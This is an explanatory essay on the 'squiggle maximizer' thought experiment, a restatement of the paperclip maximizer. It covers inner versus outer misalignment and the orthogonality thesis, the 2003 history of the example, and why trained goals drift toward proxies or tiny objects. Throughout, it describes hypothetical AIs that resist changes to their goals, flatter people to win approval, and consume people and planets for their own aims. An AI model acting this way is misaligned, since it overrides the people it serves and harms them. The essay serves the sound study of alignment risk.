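# Squiggle maximizers: the paperclip example restated as a goal about molecular patterns

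## What is a squiggle maximizer?

A squiggle maximizer is a hypothetical artificial intelligence that makes as many copies as it can of some small physical pattern, such as a molecule of a certain shape, because training happened to leave it with that goal. The pattern, or "squiggle", has no value to humans, and nobody asked the AI to make it. The idea restates a better-known thought experiment in AI safety, the paperclip maximizer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), maintains that the restatement only recovers the original point of the paperclip example.

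In the example, a company trains an AI to design medicines. It rewards good designs, the system gets better at producing them, and every test looks fine. But rewarding behaviour is not the same as writing a goal into the system, and the system has formed a preference for something that merely went along with good designs during training, which turns out to be molecules with one particular kink. ("Preference" here means only that the system searches for actions that bring the thing about, not that it feels anything.) While the system is weak, the company sees no difference, because designing medicines is also how the system gets kinked molecules. Once it is far more capable than the people around it, it builds factories and makes the molecules directly. When the easily available raw material runs out, it uses other material, including the oceans, the people and eventually other planets.

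A squiggle maximizer could have a reason to kill people without hating them. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky explains this with the older example of a paperclip maximizer, which could make more paperclips by using the atoms in people's bodies than by leaving them alive.

Most readers will know a different story, in which somebody tells a very capable AI to make paperclips and it uses everything in reach to make them. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) repeats the philosopher Nick Bostrom's wording from 2014, in which the AI "is given the final goal" of maximizing paperclip manufacture. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) also presents paperclip-making as an innocuous goal that somebody assigns and that turns out to be deadly.

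The two stories end the same way but differ in where the goal comes from and what kind of thing it is about. The goal comes from an instruction in the usual paperclip story and from an accident of training in the squiggle story. A bent wire counts as a paperclip because of what people made it for or do with it, so whether one the size of a bridge counts, or one a few nanometres long that could never hold paper, depends on human habits. Whether a molecule has particular atoms bonded in a particular order seems not to depend on people at all. An *artifact goal* is a goal about things defined by human use or making, and a *pattern goal* is a goal about things defined by physical structure alone.

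These two differences are independent. A careless chemist could deliberately give an AI a pattern goal by ordering it to make as much of one molecule as possible, and a training run could in principle leave an AI with the goal of making real paperclips that hold paper. Writers on the subject do not separate the two differences very well. GreaterWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, a wiki entry from the discussion site LessWrong, uses "paperclip-shaped-molecular-squiggles" in its first sentence, molecular squiggles a little further down, and plain paperclips through most of the rest.

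### The basic terms

A *utility function* is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. In LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer* the number is proportional to the count of paperclips multiplied by the seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. Up to a constant factor, that is

$$U = \sum_i t_i,$$

where $t_i$ is how long the $i$-th paperclip exists. Ten paperclips that last a year each score the same as one that lasts ten years. (Put "squiggle" for "paperclip" and the formula stands unchanged.) The sum has no term for people, positive or negative. It also has no point at which more paperclips stop counting: the trillionth adds as much as the first, if it lasts as long.

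A *maximizer* is an agent that picks the action it expects to produce the most of some quantity, such as paperclips. Given a choice between 100 paperclips for certain and a coin toss for 300 equally durable ones, a paperclip maximizer takes the toss, because it yields 150 on average. LessWrong's definition includes "bounded" maximizers, which have limited powers of thought. When a bounded maximizer has worked out the consequences of two actions, it always prefers the one it expects to lead to more paperclips.

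*Outer misalignment* means that the designers trained for, or specified, the wrong goal. An agent whose developers tell it to maximize retweets may learn that the efficient method is to be a toxic troll, to take a case from *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*. *Inner misalignment* means that training left the system with a goal other than the one it was trained for. For this Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, imagined an agent that learns to solve mazes in which every door happens to be red. The designers reward it by the rule

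$$O_{\text{base}} = 1 \text{ if it reached a door, } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

On those mazes a second rule gives exactly the same scores:

$$O_{\text{alt}} = 1 \text{ if it reached something red, } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Suppose an agent is trained to reach doors in mazes where the doors are the only red objects. Going to doors and going to red things earn the same reward, so the agent could learn either goal. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, it may go to a door, or it may competently go to a red object. Going to the red object would be an inner alignment failure, because the designers rewarded the right behavior but the agent learned a different goal. The medicine company in the example faces the same problem, with kinked molecules in place of red objects.

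This way of talking is accurate only if the trained system has a goal, and it may not. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish what a system is optimized to do from what it optimizes for. Their example is a bottle cap, which was designed to keep water in but doesn't search for ways to do so. They reserve the word "optimizer" for systems that search through candidates and score them against an internal objective, and they note that many neural networks may be more like the bottle cap. A squiggle maximizer has to be an optimizer in this sense, or close to it.

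The squiggle maximizer also has to be a rather extreme case of inner misalignment. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) mentions an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys, and which also came to pursue collecting keys. That is inner misalignment, but it is far from catastrophic. The same paper argues that unintended or undesirable goals are not enough to lead to human disempowerment. The agent must also, for instance, give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or value something else so strongly that it outweighs the harm. The squiggle maximizer meets both conditions by construction, since the sum above has only one kind of term.

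An agent's *ontology* is the set of kinds of things that exist in its model of the world, such as atoms and bonds for a chemist or debts and invoices for an accountant. An *ontological shift* is a change in the model that replaces or splits the things the agent's goal was about. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands in terms of how atoms move. The agent then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not fundamental and have no sharp boundaries, and its new model may not mention them. The old goal may then no longer be *well defined*, meaning that it no longer assigns a value to every outcome the agent can bring about.

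### The orthogonality thesis

The orthogonality thesis is the standard reply to the objection that anything clever enough to take a planet apart would notice that squiggles are pointless and stop. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, pictured intelligence and final goals as two perpendicular axes, with a possible agent at more or less every point of the graph. (A final goal is one the agent pursues for its own sake.) By intelligence, Bostrom meant only skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. The thesis is therefore compatible with the claim that no fully rational being could care only about paperclips, because a being might fall short of rationality in that richer sense and still plan superbly.

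The thesis comes in two strengths, and Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on an explanatory website to which Yudkowsky contributed heavily, sets them out:

- The weak form is the claim that for any goal that is feasible to pursue, somewhere in the space of possible designs there is an agent that pursues it.
- The strong form adds that such an agent need not be twisted, inefficient or blind to anything about itself. Pursuing the goal brings no difficulty beyond whatever difficulty the goal already has.

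The argument for the strong form of the thesis supposes that aliens offered humanity a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of them. They would still eat, and they would do whatever research helped. "How many paperclips would this plan produce?" and "Which plan produces a lot of them?" are questions of fact, and an agent can answer them equally well whether it wants paperclips for the aliens' money or for their own sake. The thesis doesn't cover goals that nobody could pursue even for pay, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

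One of the weaker arguments is that the space of possible minds is so enormous that it must include minds with any given goal. Arbital concedes that a sceptic could use the same reasoning to show that it includes minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5, which nobody would expect to be very capable. A better argument is that a mind with bad arithmetic makes bad predictions and so has reason to correct itself, while a mind that wants paperclips has no reason to change its goal. It can still see that science is useful, since science leads to paperclips. Arbital compares it to Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he can foresee what he would do after taking it.

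The strong form could still be false, for example if an agent could go on wanting paperclips only by staying unable to see how pointless they are, and that inability made it worse at thinking in general. In the discussion attached to the article, Yudkowsky proposed testing the thesis by whether a paperclip maximizer could reach, say, 95 per cent of the cognitive efficiency of any other agent with the same resources, and about all of its technological sophistication. He gave the thesis a 99 per cent chance of being true. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought that was far too confident, and gave some weight to the possibility that only certain goals stay stable when a powerful agent reflects on itself. He added that if orthogonality fails, human values seemed much more likely to be ruled out than the goal of making paperclips.

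How probable is a squiggle maximizer, then? The thesis gives no answer. Its weak form claims only that such agents are possible, and a possible agent may never exist. Bostrom makes the point in a footnote: a combination of goal and intelligence can be logically possible without being practically easy to build. Even the strong form concerns how well such an agent would work once it existed, and leaves open whether any training process would arrive at one. Getting from "possible" to "likely" takes a separate argument about training. (Bostrom does offer a remark of that sort in passing, that an AI with a simple goal like counting the grains of sand on Boracay would be easier to create than one with human-like values. It may well be right, but it is a claim about engineering, and the orthogonality thesis lends it no support.)

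### Three claims in one word

Calling something a squiggle combines three claims about a goal: that it arose by accident, that its object is tiny and simple, and that its object is worthless. Each claim can be true or false regardless of the other two.

The goal doesn't have to arise by accident. GreaterWrong includes the case of an AI whose designers give it the goal of increasing smiles, as a stand-in for human happiness, and which ends up "tiling the galaxy with tiny smiling faces". The faces are tiny and worthless, but the goal came from the designers, so this is an outer failure. The objects could also be large and complex. Yudkowsky has said that giant mechanical clocks would serve the argument equally well, and the guess that the objects would be small rests on a side consideration, that small things take fewer resources to make in large numbers. Finally, an accidental goal could produce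 something people value. An AI trained to write software might come to care about coral reefs, and many people would be glad to have more reefs, though perhaps not a galaxy full of them. Or the tiny pattern might be whatever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure per atom, which some hedonists would count as the best possible outcome.

The wiki entry defines a squiggle maximizer as an AI whose utility function values something humans would consider almost worthless, which requires only the third claim. The entry mentions the accident only in a historical note further down. The careless chemist's AI might qualify under that definition, but it does not qualify in the stricter sense used here, because somebody asked for the molecule.

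The three claims matter for different reasons. Most of the alarm comes from the claim that the squiggles are worthless, since people would at least argue about how bad the outcome was if what replaced humanity were itself good. The claim about where the goal comes from affects the remedy. Designers who have specified the wrong goal can try to specify a better one, but Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* argues that training hard on an exactly correct objective does not by itself put that objective inside the system. The claim that the squiggles are tiny contributes least to the catastrophe, but it turns a goal about office supplies into a goal about physics, which has consequences of its own.

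The usual paperclip story assumes a foolish instruction and a machine powerful enough to carry it out. The squiggle story depends instead on a claim about what training does to the inside of a system, which is harder to establish. It is also unclear whether "this molecular shape" keeps a definite meaning when the agent learns better physics. The utility function is a sum with one term for each squiggle, so there has to be a fact about which parts of the world are squiggles and how many there are. Chemistry seems to supply that fact, but an agent that learns what lies underneath chemistry may find that its new model of the world has no atoms to count.

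## Was the paperclip example always about molecules?

Yudkowsky's account of the paperclip example is partly a historical claim, and much of it can be checked because the early discussion took place on public mailing lists. In a December 2018 tweet quoted on LessWrong, he described the original idea as a superintelligence whose goals had gone so wrong that they looked random to people. The things that gave it the most value per gram happened to be "tiny molecular structures resembling a paperclip". On this account, nobody asked for paperclips, and the resemblance is a coincidence. The texts from 2003 give this account only limited support, though one of his other examples from that spring comes close to it.

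### The two texts of 2003

The earliest known paperclip example is in a message that Yudkowsky sent on 11 March 2003 to Extropians, a mailing list about far-future technology. Hostile AIs disturbed him because he thought they would have none of the human qualities that the thread was about, only intelligence "devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". In his next sentence, which is quoted on LessWrong's discussion page for the wiki entry, he added that this seems stupid to people only because they bring their full moral outlook to it. He didn't say how the AI came by its goal, and he didn't mention molecules. Elsewhere in the thread, he said that AIXI-tl, a mathematical design for an agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, would be extremely effective and permanently hostile. AIXI-tl maximizes a reward signal by design, so this example doesn't support the claim that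 he had accidental goals in mind.

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, used paperclips twice. He first used them to argue that artificial minds need not have human motives. A superintelligence could have a "completely arbitrary" goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and would resist any attempt to change it. Later he explained how this might happen: an AI's well-meaning programmers might "make a big mistake in designing its goal system", and the AI would then turn the Earth, and then more and more of space, into "paperclip manufacturing facilities". The paperclips seem to be ordinary ones, and molecules come up only when Bostrom lists molecular manufacturing among the technologies a superintelligence might develop.

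Bostrom's programmers did not order any paperclips. The familiar story of an order obeyed too well is in neither of the 2003 texts. But Bostrom's version isn't a squiggle story either. He recommended building a superintelligence with a "definite, declarative goal-structure", meaning that its top goal would be written down explicitly inside it. In a system like that, a bad goal is there because the designers put it there, even if they failed to see what they were putting in. And he did warn readers to be careful what they wish for from a superintelligence, "because we might get it", which is close to the moral that most people now draw from paperclips. (He attached the warning to a different example, a false utopia that people would want in advance and that would leave out something essential.)

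### Tiny smiling faces

Tiny worthless objects did enter the discussion in 2003, through a different argument. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) had proposed a way to make powerful machines love people. Relatively simple machines would first learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Builders would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into more complex ones, which would find human happiness rewarding and human unhappiness punishing. People often shorten this to "train an AI on smiles", which is a bit unfair to Hibbard. He also wanted the machines to predict future happiness, and he warned against reducing their values to one number such as average happiness, since a machine could raise the average by letting unhappy people die.

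Yudkowsky's first objection was about self-modification, not tiny objects. In December 2002, in an exchange with Hibbard (2002), he argued that a simple system running on reward and punishment would "almost instantly short out" once it could modify itself. The system would delete its reward mechanism because the mechanism might change its current goals.

By 29 May 2003 he had a different objection. A goal of happiness "in human facial expressions, voices and body language", he wrote, "gets satisfied by quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The AI would appear to work as long as it couldn't physically replace people with mannequins, or expected to lose the fight. He wrote this eleven weeks after the paperclip message and about two months before Bostrom's paper went online. It contains nearly all of the squiggle story but doesn't mention paperclips.

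Hibbard (2003) replied the next day that an intelligent mind would come to connect happiness with family, food, freedom and meaningful work, much as a baby's simple liking for milk and warmth grows into love for its mother. He loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but had never been tempted to replace her with a doll and a tape recording. This is a good reply to the view that simple rewards must produce simple values, but it assumes that the machine's values would grow the way a baby's do, which Yudkowsky doubted.

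Yudkowsky's chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, which circulated in draft by June 2006 and was published in 2008, replaced the mannequins with smiling faces. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* reproduces the passage. The AI "appears to work fine during development", but once it has its own nanotechnology, it may find that it can achieve its goal by filling the galaxy with the faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard called the assumptions contradictory because Yudkowsky's AI was intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a tiny smiley face from a human one.

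Yudkowsky answered that it could tell them apart perfectly well. He made the point in emails that Hibbard (2006) quoted and answered at length, and again in *Magical Categories* (2008): noticing that two pictures differ is easy, but sorting them into wanted and unwanted the way a particular person would is another matter. If there are $N$ possible pictures, there are $2^N$ ways to sort them into "smile" and "not a smile". Labelling $n$ of the pictures rules out every way of sorting that disagrees with a label, and leaves

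$$2^{N-n}$$

ways that fit all the labels. For black-and-white pictures 256 pixels on a side, $N$ is $2^{65536}$, so no training set that anyone could assemble makes a noticeable dent. What the AI does with a new kind of picture depends on how it generalizes, and the labels can't settle that.

In Yudkowsky's worked example, the trainers label three smiles as positive and a handful of frowns, cats, boats and cars as negative. The training data include no molecular smiley faces, because nobody could make any at the time. A rule that accepts only human smiles fits this data, but so does a rule that also accepts molecular smileys. Yudkowsky compared the case to a story, which he admitted might not be true, about a neural network that the US Army wanted for spotting camouflaged tanks. In the story, all the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and all the others on sunny days, so the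 network learned to recognize cloudy weather.

Hibbard made a better argument than the charge of contradiction when he pointed out that people also learn their categories from limited examples and mostly end up agreeing. A machine reinforced for agreeing with them should learn what they all know, that a molecular smiley is not a human being. This is a fair objection to the claim that such training must fail. But it does little to defend the 2001 design, in which recognition stops learning once it is hard-wired, and Hibbard had already abandoned that feature. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, from 2012, he conceded a different flaw, that the AI might modify people to make them easier to satisfy, and called the smiley-face argument moot.

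A galaxy of tiny smiling faces resembles squiggles in that the faces are small and come from training that went wrong. But in Hibbard's design, the training error happens in the first machine, which learns a bad definition of happiness that the builders then deliberately install in the second. The second machine pursues exactly what its builders gave it, so from its side the failure is an outer one. Yudkowsky also argued that a perfect concept of a human smile would not save anyone, because the AI would "rip off your face, wire it into a permanent smile" and start making copies. In that case, the AI has learned the concept correctly, and the mistake is in the goal itself. Yudkowsky didn't give the two kinds of failure separate names, and the terms inner and outer alignment date only from 2019.

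### How the goal became an order

Meanwhile, paperclips had become a stock example. In February 2004, on SL4, another mailing list, Yudkowsky mentioned "making lots of paperclips" and creating a stable friendly AI as two things an AI might do, without explaining the paperclips. In 2012 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who credited the example to Yudkowsky, imagined an AI that would destroy the Earth "to get more iron for paperclips", so he was thinking of metal ones.

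Bostrom's wording also changed. In his 2003 paper, the programmers make a mistake, while in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the AI simply receives the goal. By February 2022, Wikipedia's article *Instrumental convergence* described an AI "tasked with manufacturing paperclips" and attributed the thought experiment to Bostrom in 2003, although nobody in the 2003 paper assigns that task.

Yudkowsky did little to stop this, at least at first. In a summary of his views that Econlib (2016) printed with a reply, he used a paperclip maximizer to explain why an AI might kill people it doesn't hate. He left out both training and molecular shapes, so readers of the summary had no reason to imagine anything but paperclips. This is only weak evidence of what he meant in 2003, since the argument about people's atoms works wherever the goal came from.

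He did object elsewhere. His article *Paperclip* on Arbital, a site active from about 2015 to 2017, rejected the reading in which somebody gives the AI the goal of making paperclips. In the article, something like "a tiny string of atoms in the shape of a paperclip" satisfies the AI. The December 2018 tweet gave much the same account, and on 27 October 2022 he attacked the usual reading again. *What's wrong with the paperclips scenario?*, a reader's question on LessWrong, quotes him as calling it "exactly the misunderstanding I'm complaining about" and calling the lesson people draw from it "false and not valuable". The reader asked why everybody used the example, *Superintelligence* included, if it was wrong. One commenter suggested that in Yudkowsky's version the builders had aimed at something more useful, but the AI latched on to "make paperclips". Another asked why he had waited a decade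 to complain, apparently unaware of the Arbital article and the 2018 tweet.

### The renaming

LessWrong's wiki entry was still called "Paperclip Maximizer" when it was edited on 23 September 2020. The version on GreaterWrong, last edited on 5 April 2023, has the new name. A bibliography that dates the entry to 2022 still has the old text, so the change probably came in 2022 or early 2023. Two edits by Raymond Arnold come immediately before the April 2023 edit in the revision list, and their size and position fit the renaming.

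LessWrong preserves the text of the edits, which shows the editor becoming more careful. The first version of a new "Historical Note" stated as fact that the originally intended lesson was inner alignment failure. The next version attributed this claim with "Yudkowsky has since stated", which is as much as the evidence allows. It also dropped a claim that Yudkowsky and Bostrom had first discussed the idea in conversation, and instead credited Yudkowsky's message to Extropians. But the new sentence credits that message with a *squiggle* maximizer, and the message doesn't mention squiggles. The old entry had credited Bostrom and had listed the tiny smiling faces separately, among "similar thought experiments".

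Two commenters on the site's discussion page objected to the new name. The first granted that it might help spread the newer idea, but wrote that "epistemically this makes no sense" because a squiggle maximizer is "a different idea", and called the fact that the two ideas had once been the same "just etymology". The second agreed, saying that the paperclip story is good for beginners and that nobody believes it will happen exactly as told. To this commenter, the squiggle version looked more like a theory of what a real AI would end up doing, and they had seen no argument that molecular squiggles were more likely than paperclips or anything else.

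The first commenter seems to be right, and would be even if Yudkowsky had been thinking of molecules all along. What he privately meant in 2003 can explain where the phrase came from, but many people have since used it to argue about an AI that does what somebody told it to do.

### What Yudkowsky meant in 2003

There is good evidence that Yudkowsky never thought the main danger was obedience. On 10 May 2003 he told Hibbard that few people want to destroy the world on purpose and that the problem is "people doing it by accident" (Yudkowsky, 2003). He considered it dangerous to believe that "AIs just do what they're told". The scary part, he wrote, was someone getting the definitions wrong, so that the AI did not do what they thought it would. But a wrong definition is a mistake in specifying the goal, which fits Bostrom's programmers at least as well as it fits a squiggle maximizer. The mannequins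 from nineteen days later are better evidence, and make it quite believable that he already had something like squiggles in mind when he wrote about paperclips. However, his 2003 paperclip message doesn't mention molecules, and the Arbital article that describes paperclips as strings of atoms was written more than a decade later.

Yudkowsky believes that he made the connection in an early message. In February 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find the message, probably to Extropians or SL4, in which he first described losing control of an AI's utility function and ending up with "tiny molecules shaped like paperclips". A LessWrong commenter had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, search for it. Claude found no mention of paperclips on either list before March 2003 and no sign that anyone had claimed the money. It may have missed things, since it dated the earliest discussion of paperclips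 on SL4 to June 2004, although Yudkowsky had mentioned them there in passing four months earlier. The message may exist but not have been found, or over the years he may have merged the paperclips from March with the mannequins from May.

Who thought of paperclips first is just as uncertain. Yudkowsky told the podcaster Sam Harris in 2018, "As far as I know, it's me", and his message does predate the conference where Bostrom presented the paper, since the conference began on 28 July 2003. But Bostrom must have written the paper some time before that. The paper cites Yudkowsky for two other things and credits nobody for the paperclips. The two men had been in contact for years. Yudkowsky (1998) was already debating on Extropians in December 1998 with Bostrom, who doubted that a superintelligence would have to be moral. Either could have picked up the example from the other in an unrecorded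 conversation. Even if Bostrom got it from Yudkowsky, he could not have misread an account of the goal's origin in the message of 11 March, because the message didn't give one.

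## How could training produce such a goal, and why would the product be tiny?

Since 2003, Yudkowsky has written at length about how an AI could end up with a goal like making paperclips, most recently with Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and its online supplement. They argue that training could give an AI a goal nobody chose. The argument that such an AI would make something tiny is separate. It concerns the resources needed to make each item, and would apply equally to an AI whose goal somebody had typed in.

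### Training adjusts behaviour

A modern AI is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train it mostly by gradient descent. They run the network on some examples, measure how badly it did, work out which small change to each weight would have made it do better, and make all those changes at once. In symbols,

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta),$$

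where $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $L$ is the measure of how badly the network did, $\nabla L$ is the direction in which $L$ rises fastest, and $\eta$ is a small number that sets the size of the step. $L$ depends on what the network outputs. It has no term for why the network outputs it. (Developers often add a term that keeps the weights small, but that isn't about motives either.) If two networks give the same outputs on every training example, they get the same score, even if one wants what its developers want and the other wants kinked molecules.

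*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an essay in the supplement, compares this with the evolution of squirrels. A squirrel that understood winter, and stored food so that it could survive and mate in spring, would hide nuts. So would a squirrel that had an urge to hide nuts but didn't know why. Natural selection produced the urge, because planning takes a much more sophisticated brain and the squirrels' ancestors had to get through the winter without one. The urge doesn't work very well. The few studies available suggest that squirrels lose upwards of 70 per cent of the nuts they hide, mostly because they forget where they put them.

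The squirrel example involves only one urge, but several drives can produce a single behaviour. In another essay in the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine training an AI to paint a barn red. The AI might come to like moving its arm in smooth, regular patterns, getting approving looks from the owner, or seeing bright colours. They think it would most likely end up with a collection of such preferences that together happen to get the barn painted.

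It is hard to dispute that many goals would produce the behavior that training rewards, but the intended goal would produce it too. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast*, which accompanies a scenario about the near future of AI, lists several hypotheses about the goals that training leaves behind. One is that they will be proxies, meaning things that merely went along with high reward in training, but the forecast notes that the goals the developers intended are decent proxies too. Another is that the AI will come to want reward itself, because "try to get reinforced" is arguably the strategy that training reinforces most. The closest human parallel the forecast gives is drug addiction, and most people don't become addicts. Whether unintended goals are more likely than the intended one depends on which goals gradient descent tends to find, and critics of the argument dispute this.

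### Why a by-product of success might win

Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to pick up whatever is easiest to turn into useful behaviour right away. Beavers, for example, plug holes when they hear running water, and in experiments they ignored visible leaks that experimenters had made silent. Leaks normally make noise, so a beaver that reacts to the noise repairs its dam about as well as one that cares about leaks.

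Human taste works in a similar way. Natural selection gave people a taste for sugar because that taste was easy to connect to an existing reward system, and sweet things were mostly good for our ancestors where they lived. Making people want nutritious food as such would have been much harder, since it required genes for a concept of health, for knowing which foods are healthy, and for connecting that knowledge to appetite. The resulting preferences can be oddly specific. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* points out that people like ice cream frozen but not melted, though melting doesn't change the nutrients.

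In both examples, animals had to eat or dam streams before they could understand why, so evolution had only crude signals to work with. This is less true of a language model, because its developers first train it to predict enormous amounts of human text and only afterwards train it to be helpful. It learns a good deal from that text about what people mean by "healthy" or "helpful", so the later training can build on the concept the developers want. This difference weakens the analogy and makes the model more likely to learn the intended goal than an animal was.

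Yudkowsky and Soares have a second argument that doesn't depend on the timing. Suppose gradient descent could produce only AIs that pursue long-term goals, with no squirrel-like urges. The training data still wouldn't distinguish the goal of helping people from the goal of getting them to say that the AI has helped. They suggest that recent chatbots' tendency to flatter people shows that training has favoured the second goal. The problem may be worse than they suggest. Whenever a person rates a flattering answer above a useful one, the data fit the second goal better than the first, so an AI that learned the data perfectly would learn the wrong goal.

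Wanting approval is still very different from wanting a molecular pattern, because approval involves people, at least as long as the AI has no other way to get it.

### What a more capable agent does

The drives an AI acquires in training produce good behaviour at a certain level of intelligence, with certain inputs and certain options. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a chatbot's friendliness as a balance among forces inside it, and expect the balance to shift when the AI becomes smarter or gains control over its surroundings. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), Ngo, Chan and Mindermann make the similar but more cautious claim that, without substantial effort to prevent it, very capable AIs could learn goals that conflict with human interests and that carry over to situations unlike those in training.

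The comparison is again with food. When people became able to make whatever they liked, they made foods that tasted better to them than anything their ancestors ate, and eating only those foods is bad for them. The book adds that even detailed knowledge of human tastes would not have been enough to predict what people would make. As *And it was surprisingly good* retells the example, aliens who had studied human evolution could have worked out that people would like fat, sugar and salt. But bear fat with honey and salt flakes fits that description at least as well as ice cream does, and which food people like best depends on details of the tongue and brain that the aliens had no reason to look at.

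Humans also show how little of the original "training target" can survive. Evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, yet men did not rush to donate when sperm banks were invented. In an online poll, Yudkowsky and Soares asked people to imagine a shady superbeing who would, for one dollar, arrange for a million children to be born with one of their chromosomes each. Of more than 1,500 people, about 49 per cent refused. When the price was \$10,000, only 30 per cent accepted. Yudkowsky and Soares equate the offer with having 21,739 children, because a person has 46 chromosomes. But a child gets only 23 from each parent, so the right number is about 43,500, which makes the refusals more striking. They warn against taking the poll too seriously, since the respondents were not a random sample and some may have distrusted the superbeing. Still, the poll is reasonable evidence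 that very few people want copies of their genes above all else, though it would be a poor measure of how much they want children.

While the AI that likes approving looks is weak, the easiest way for it to get one is to do good work for somebody. Once it can build whatever it wants, there may be a much easier way, depending on what the drive responds to. If a certain arrangement of eyes and mouth is enough, the AI can build a face with no person behind it. If the drive responds to some still simpler feature, the AI doesn't need the face either. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* argues more generally that flourishing people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, so they have a place in the AI's plans only if it cares about flourishing people in particular.

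A sufficiently capable AI could also change itself, and it would judge possible changes by the preferences it already had. In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that has an impulse of curiosity but isn't fond of it. The AI might remove the impulse once it could calculate directly which questions were worth investigating. But an AI that likes to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall would keep that preference, much as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people. Small differences in the AI's early thoughts could decide which drives survive. If so, even a complete list of the drives present at the end of training would not be enough to predict the final goal.

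The account makes it plausible that a powerful AI would produce something that looks nothing like what its developers rewarded, but it doesn't make any particular product likely. Nothing in it so far suggests that the product would be small, and its examples are ordinary portions of ice cream and cheesecakes larger than most buildings.

### One point per object

Yudkowsky gave a reason to expect small things in a 2024 comment on a post by the alignment researcher Richard Ngo. He wrote that people don't make their paperclips the size of skyscrapers, and that they buy cookies that cost a dollar rather than a hundred thousand dollars, because wasting resources on one pleasure leaves less for the next. Many utility functions give one point for each thing of the right kind, so an agent with one of them gets the most points by making each thing as small as possible while still having it count.

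Suppose the AI has a mass $M$ of raw material, and an object needs a mass of at least $m_{\min}$ to count. If it makes objects of mass $m$, it scores

$$U = \frac{M}{m},$$

which is greatest when $m = m_{\min}$. An ordinary paperclip weighs about a gram. A gram of carbon contains about $5 \times 10^{22}$ atoms, enough for $5 \times 10^{19}$ patterns of 1,000 atoms each. An AI that counted a paperclip and a pattern equally would therefore get fifty billion billion points from the gram instead of one. Even if its factories ruined all but one in a million of the patterns, it would be ahead by a factor of $5 \times 10^{13}$. With a gap this wide, the AI doesn't have to be very good at chemistry for the small version to win.

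The argument for tiny paperclips holds only if the AI counts them as paperclips, though. If a paperclip had to be able to hold paper, $m_{\min}$ would be close to the mass of a normal paperclip, and the argument would imply normal paperclips. How far the object can shrink depends on where the AI's learned concept ends, and training gives no information about that if every example was of ordinary size.

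The assumption of one point per object also does a lot of work. Let an object of mass $m$ be worth $m^a$ points instead. The total is then

$$U = \frac{M}{m} \times m^a = M\,m^{a-1}.$$

With $a = 0$ this is the case above. With $a = \tfrac{1}{2}$, a heavier object is worth more, but not in proportion to its mass, so many small objects are still worth more than one large object of the same total mass. With $a = 1$, only the total mass matters, so the AI has no preference between one huge object and a great many specks. With $a = 2$, a single two-gram object scores 4 and two one-gram objects score 2 in total, so the best plan is to put everything into one object. The product is therefore tiny only if an object's worth grows more slowly than its mass, which is a weaker condition than every object having the same worth.

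Diamond shows how easily the answer can turn around. Each carbon atom inside a diamond has bonds to four other carbon atoms, while atoms at the surface lack at least one of these neighbours. Imagine an AI that scores a point for every carbon atom with four carbon neighbours. The smallest cluster that scores anything has five carbon atoms, one in the middle and four around it, and earns one point. In a cube-shaped crystal of $N$ atoms, roughly $3N^{2/3}$ are on the faces and lack neighbours, if one ignores the details at edges and corners, so the score is about

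$$N - 3N^{2/3}.$$

A crystal of 1,000 atoms scores about 700. In a one-gram crystal, only about one atom in twelve million fails to score. The AI would therefore build the largest diamonds it could, because the same carbon scores about 40 per cent more in large crystals than in 1,000-atom ones, and five times as much as in five-atom clusters.

If the same AI scored one point for each separate diamond, it would do the opposite and make crystals as tiny as its concept of a diamond allowed. English barely marks the difference between wanting diamond and wanting diamonds, but one goal leads to boulders and the other to dust. (In a sense the boulder is still made of tiny patterns, each one an atom with its four bonds. The patterns can share atoms with their neighbours, and that is why packing them together saves material.)

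Even with diminishing returns, the AI has a reason to make squiggles small. As long as each extra squiggle adds something to the score, more are better than fewer, and the AI can make more of them if they are small. The inference fails when the score stops rising. An AI that wanted only a thousand squiggles could make them any size. Such a limited goal could still be bad for everyone else. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?* describes an AI that wants only to paint one particular car red. That AI could keep using resources to build sensors, so that it became ever more certain the car was red, and fortifications, so that nobody could ever paint it blue.

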